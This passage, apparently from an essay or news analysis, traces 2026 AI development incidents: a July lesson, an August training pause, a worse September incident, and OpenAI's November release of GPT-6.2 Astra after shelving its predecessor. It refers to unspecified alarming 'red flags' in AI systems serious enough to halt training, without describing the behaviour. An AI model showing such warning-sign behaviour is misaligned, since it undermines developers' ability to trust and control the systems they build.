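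The September incident is a worse sign because it came after the August pause and the extra precautions. The lessons of July evidently weren't enough for a system the same company built two months later. Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were seeing a "steady trickle of red flags", none alarming enough to make most developers change course. The red flags in 2026 were alarming enough to stop some training for a few weeks. By November, TecAdmin's list of new models included GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after OpenAI had shelved its predecessor.
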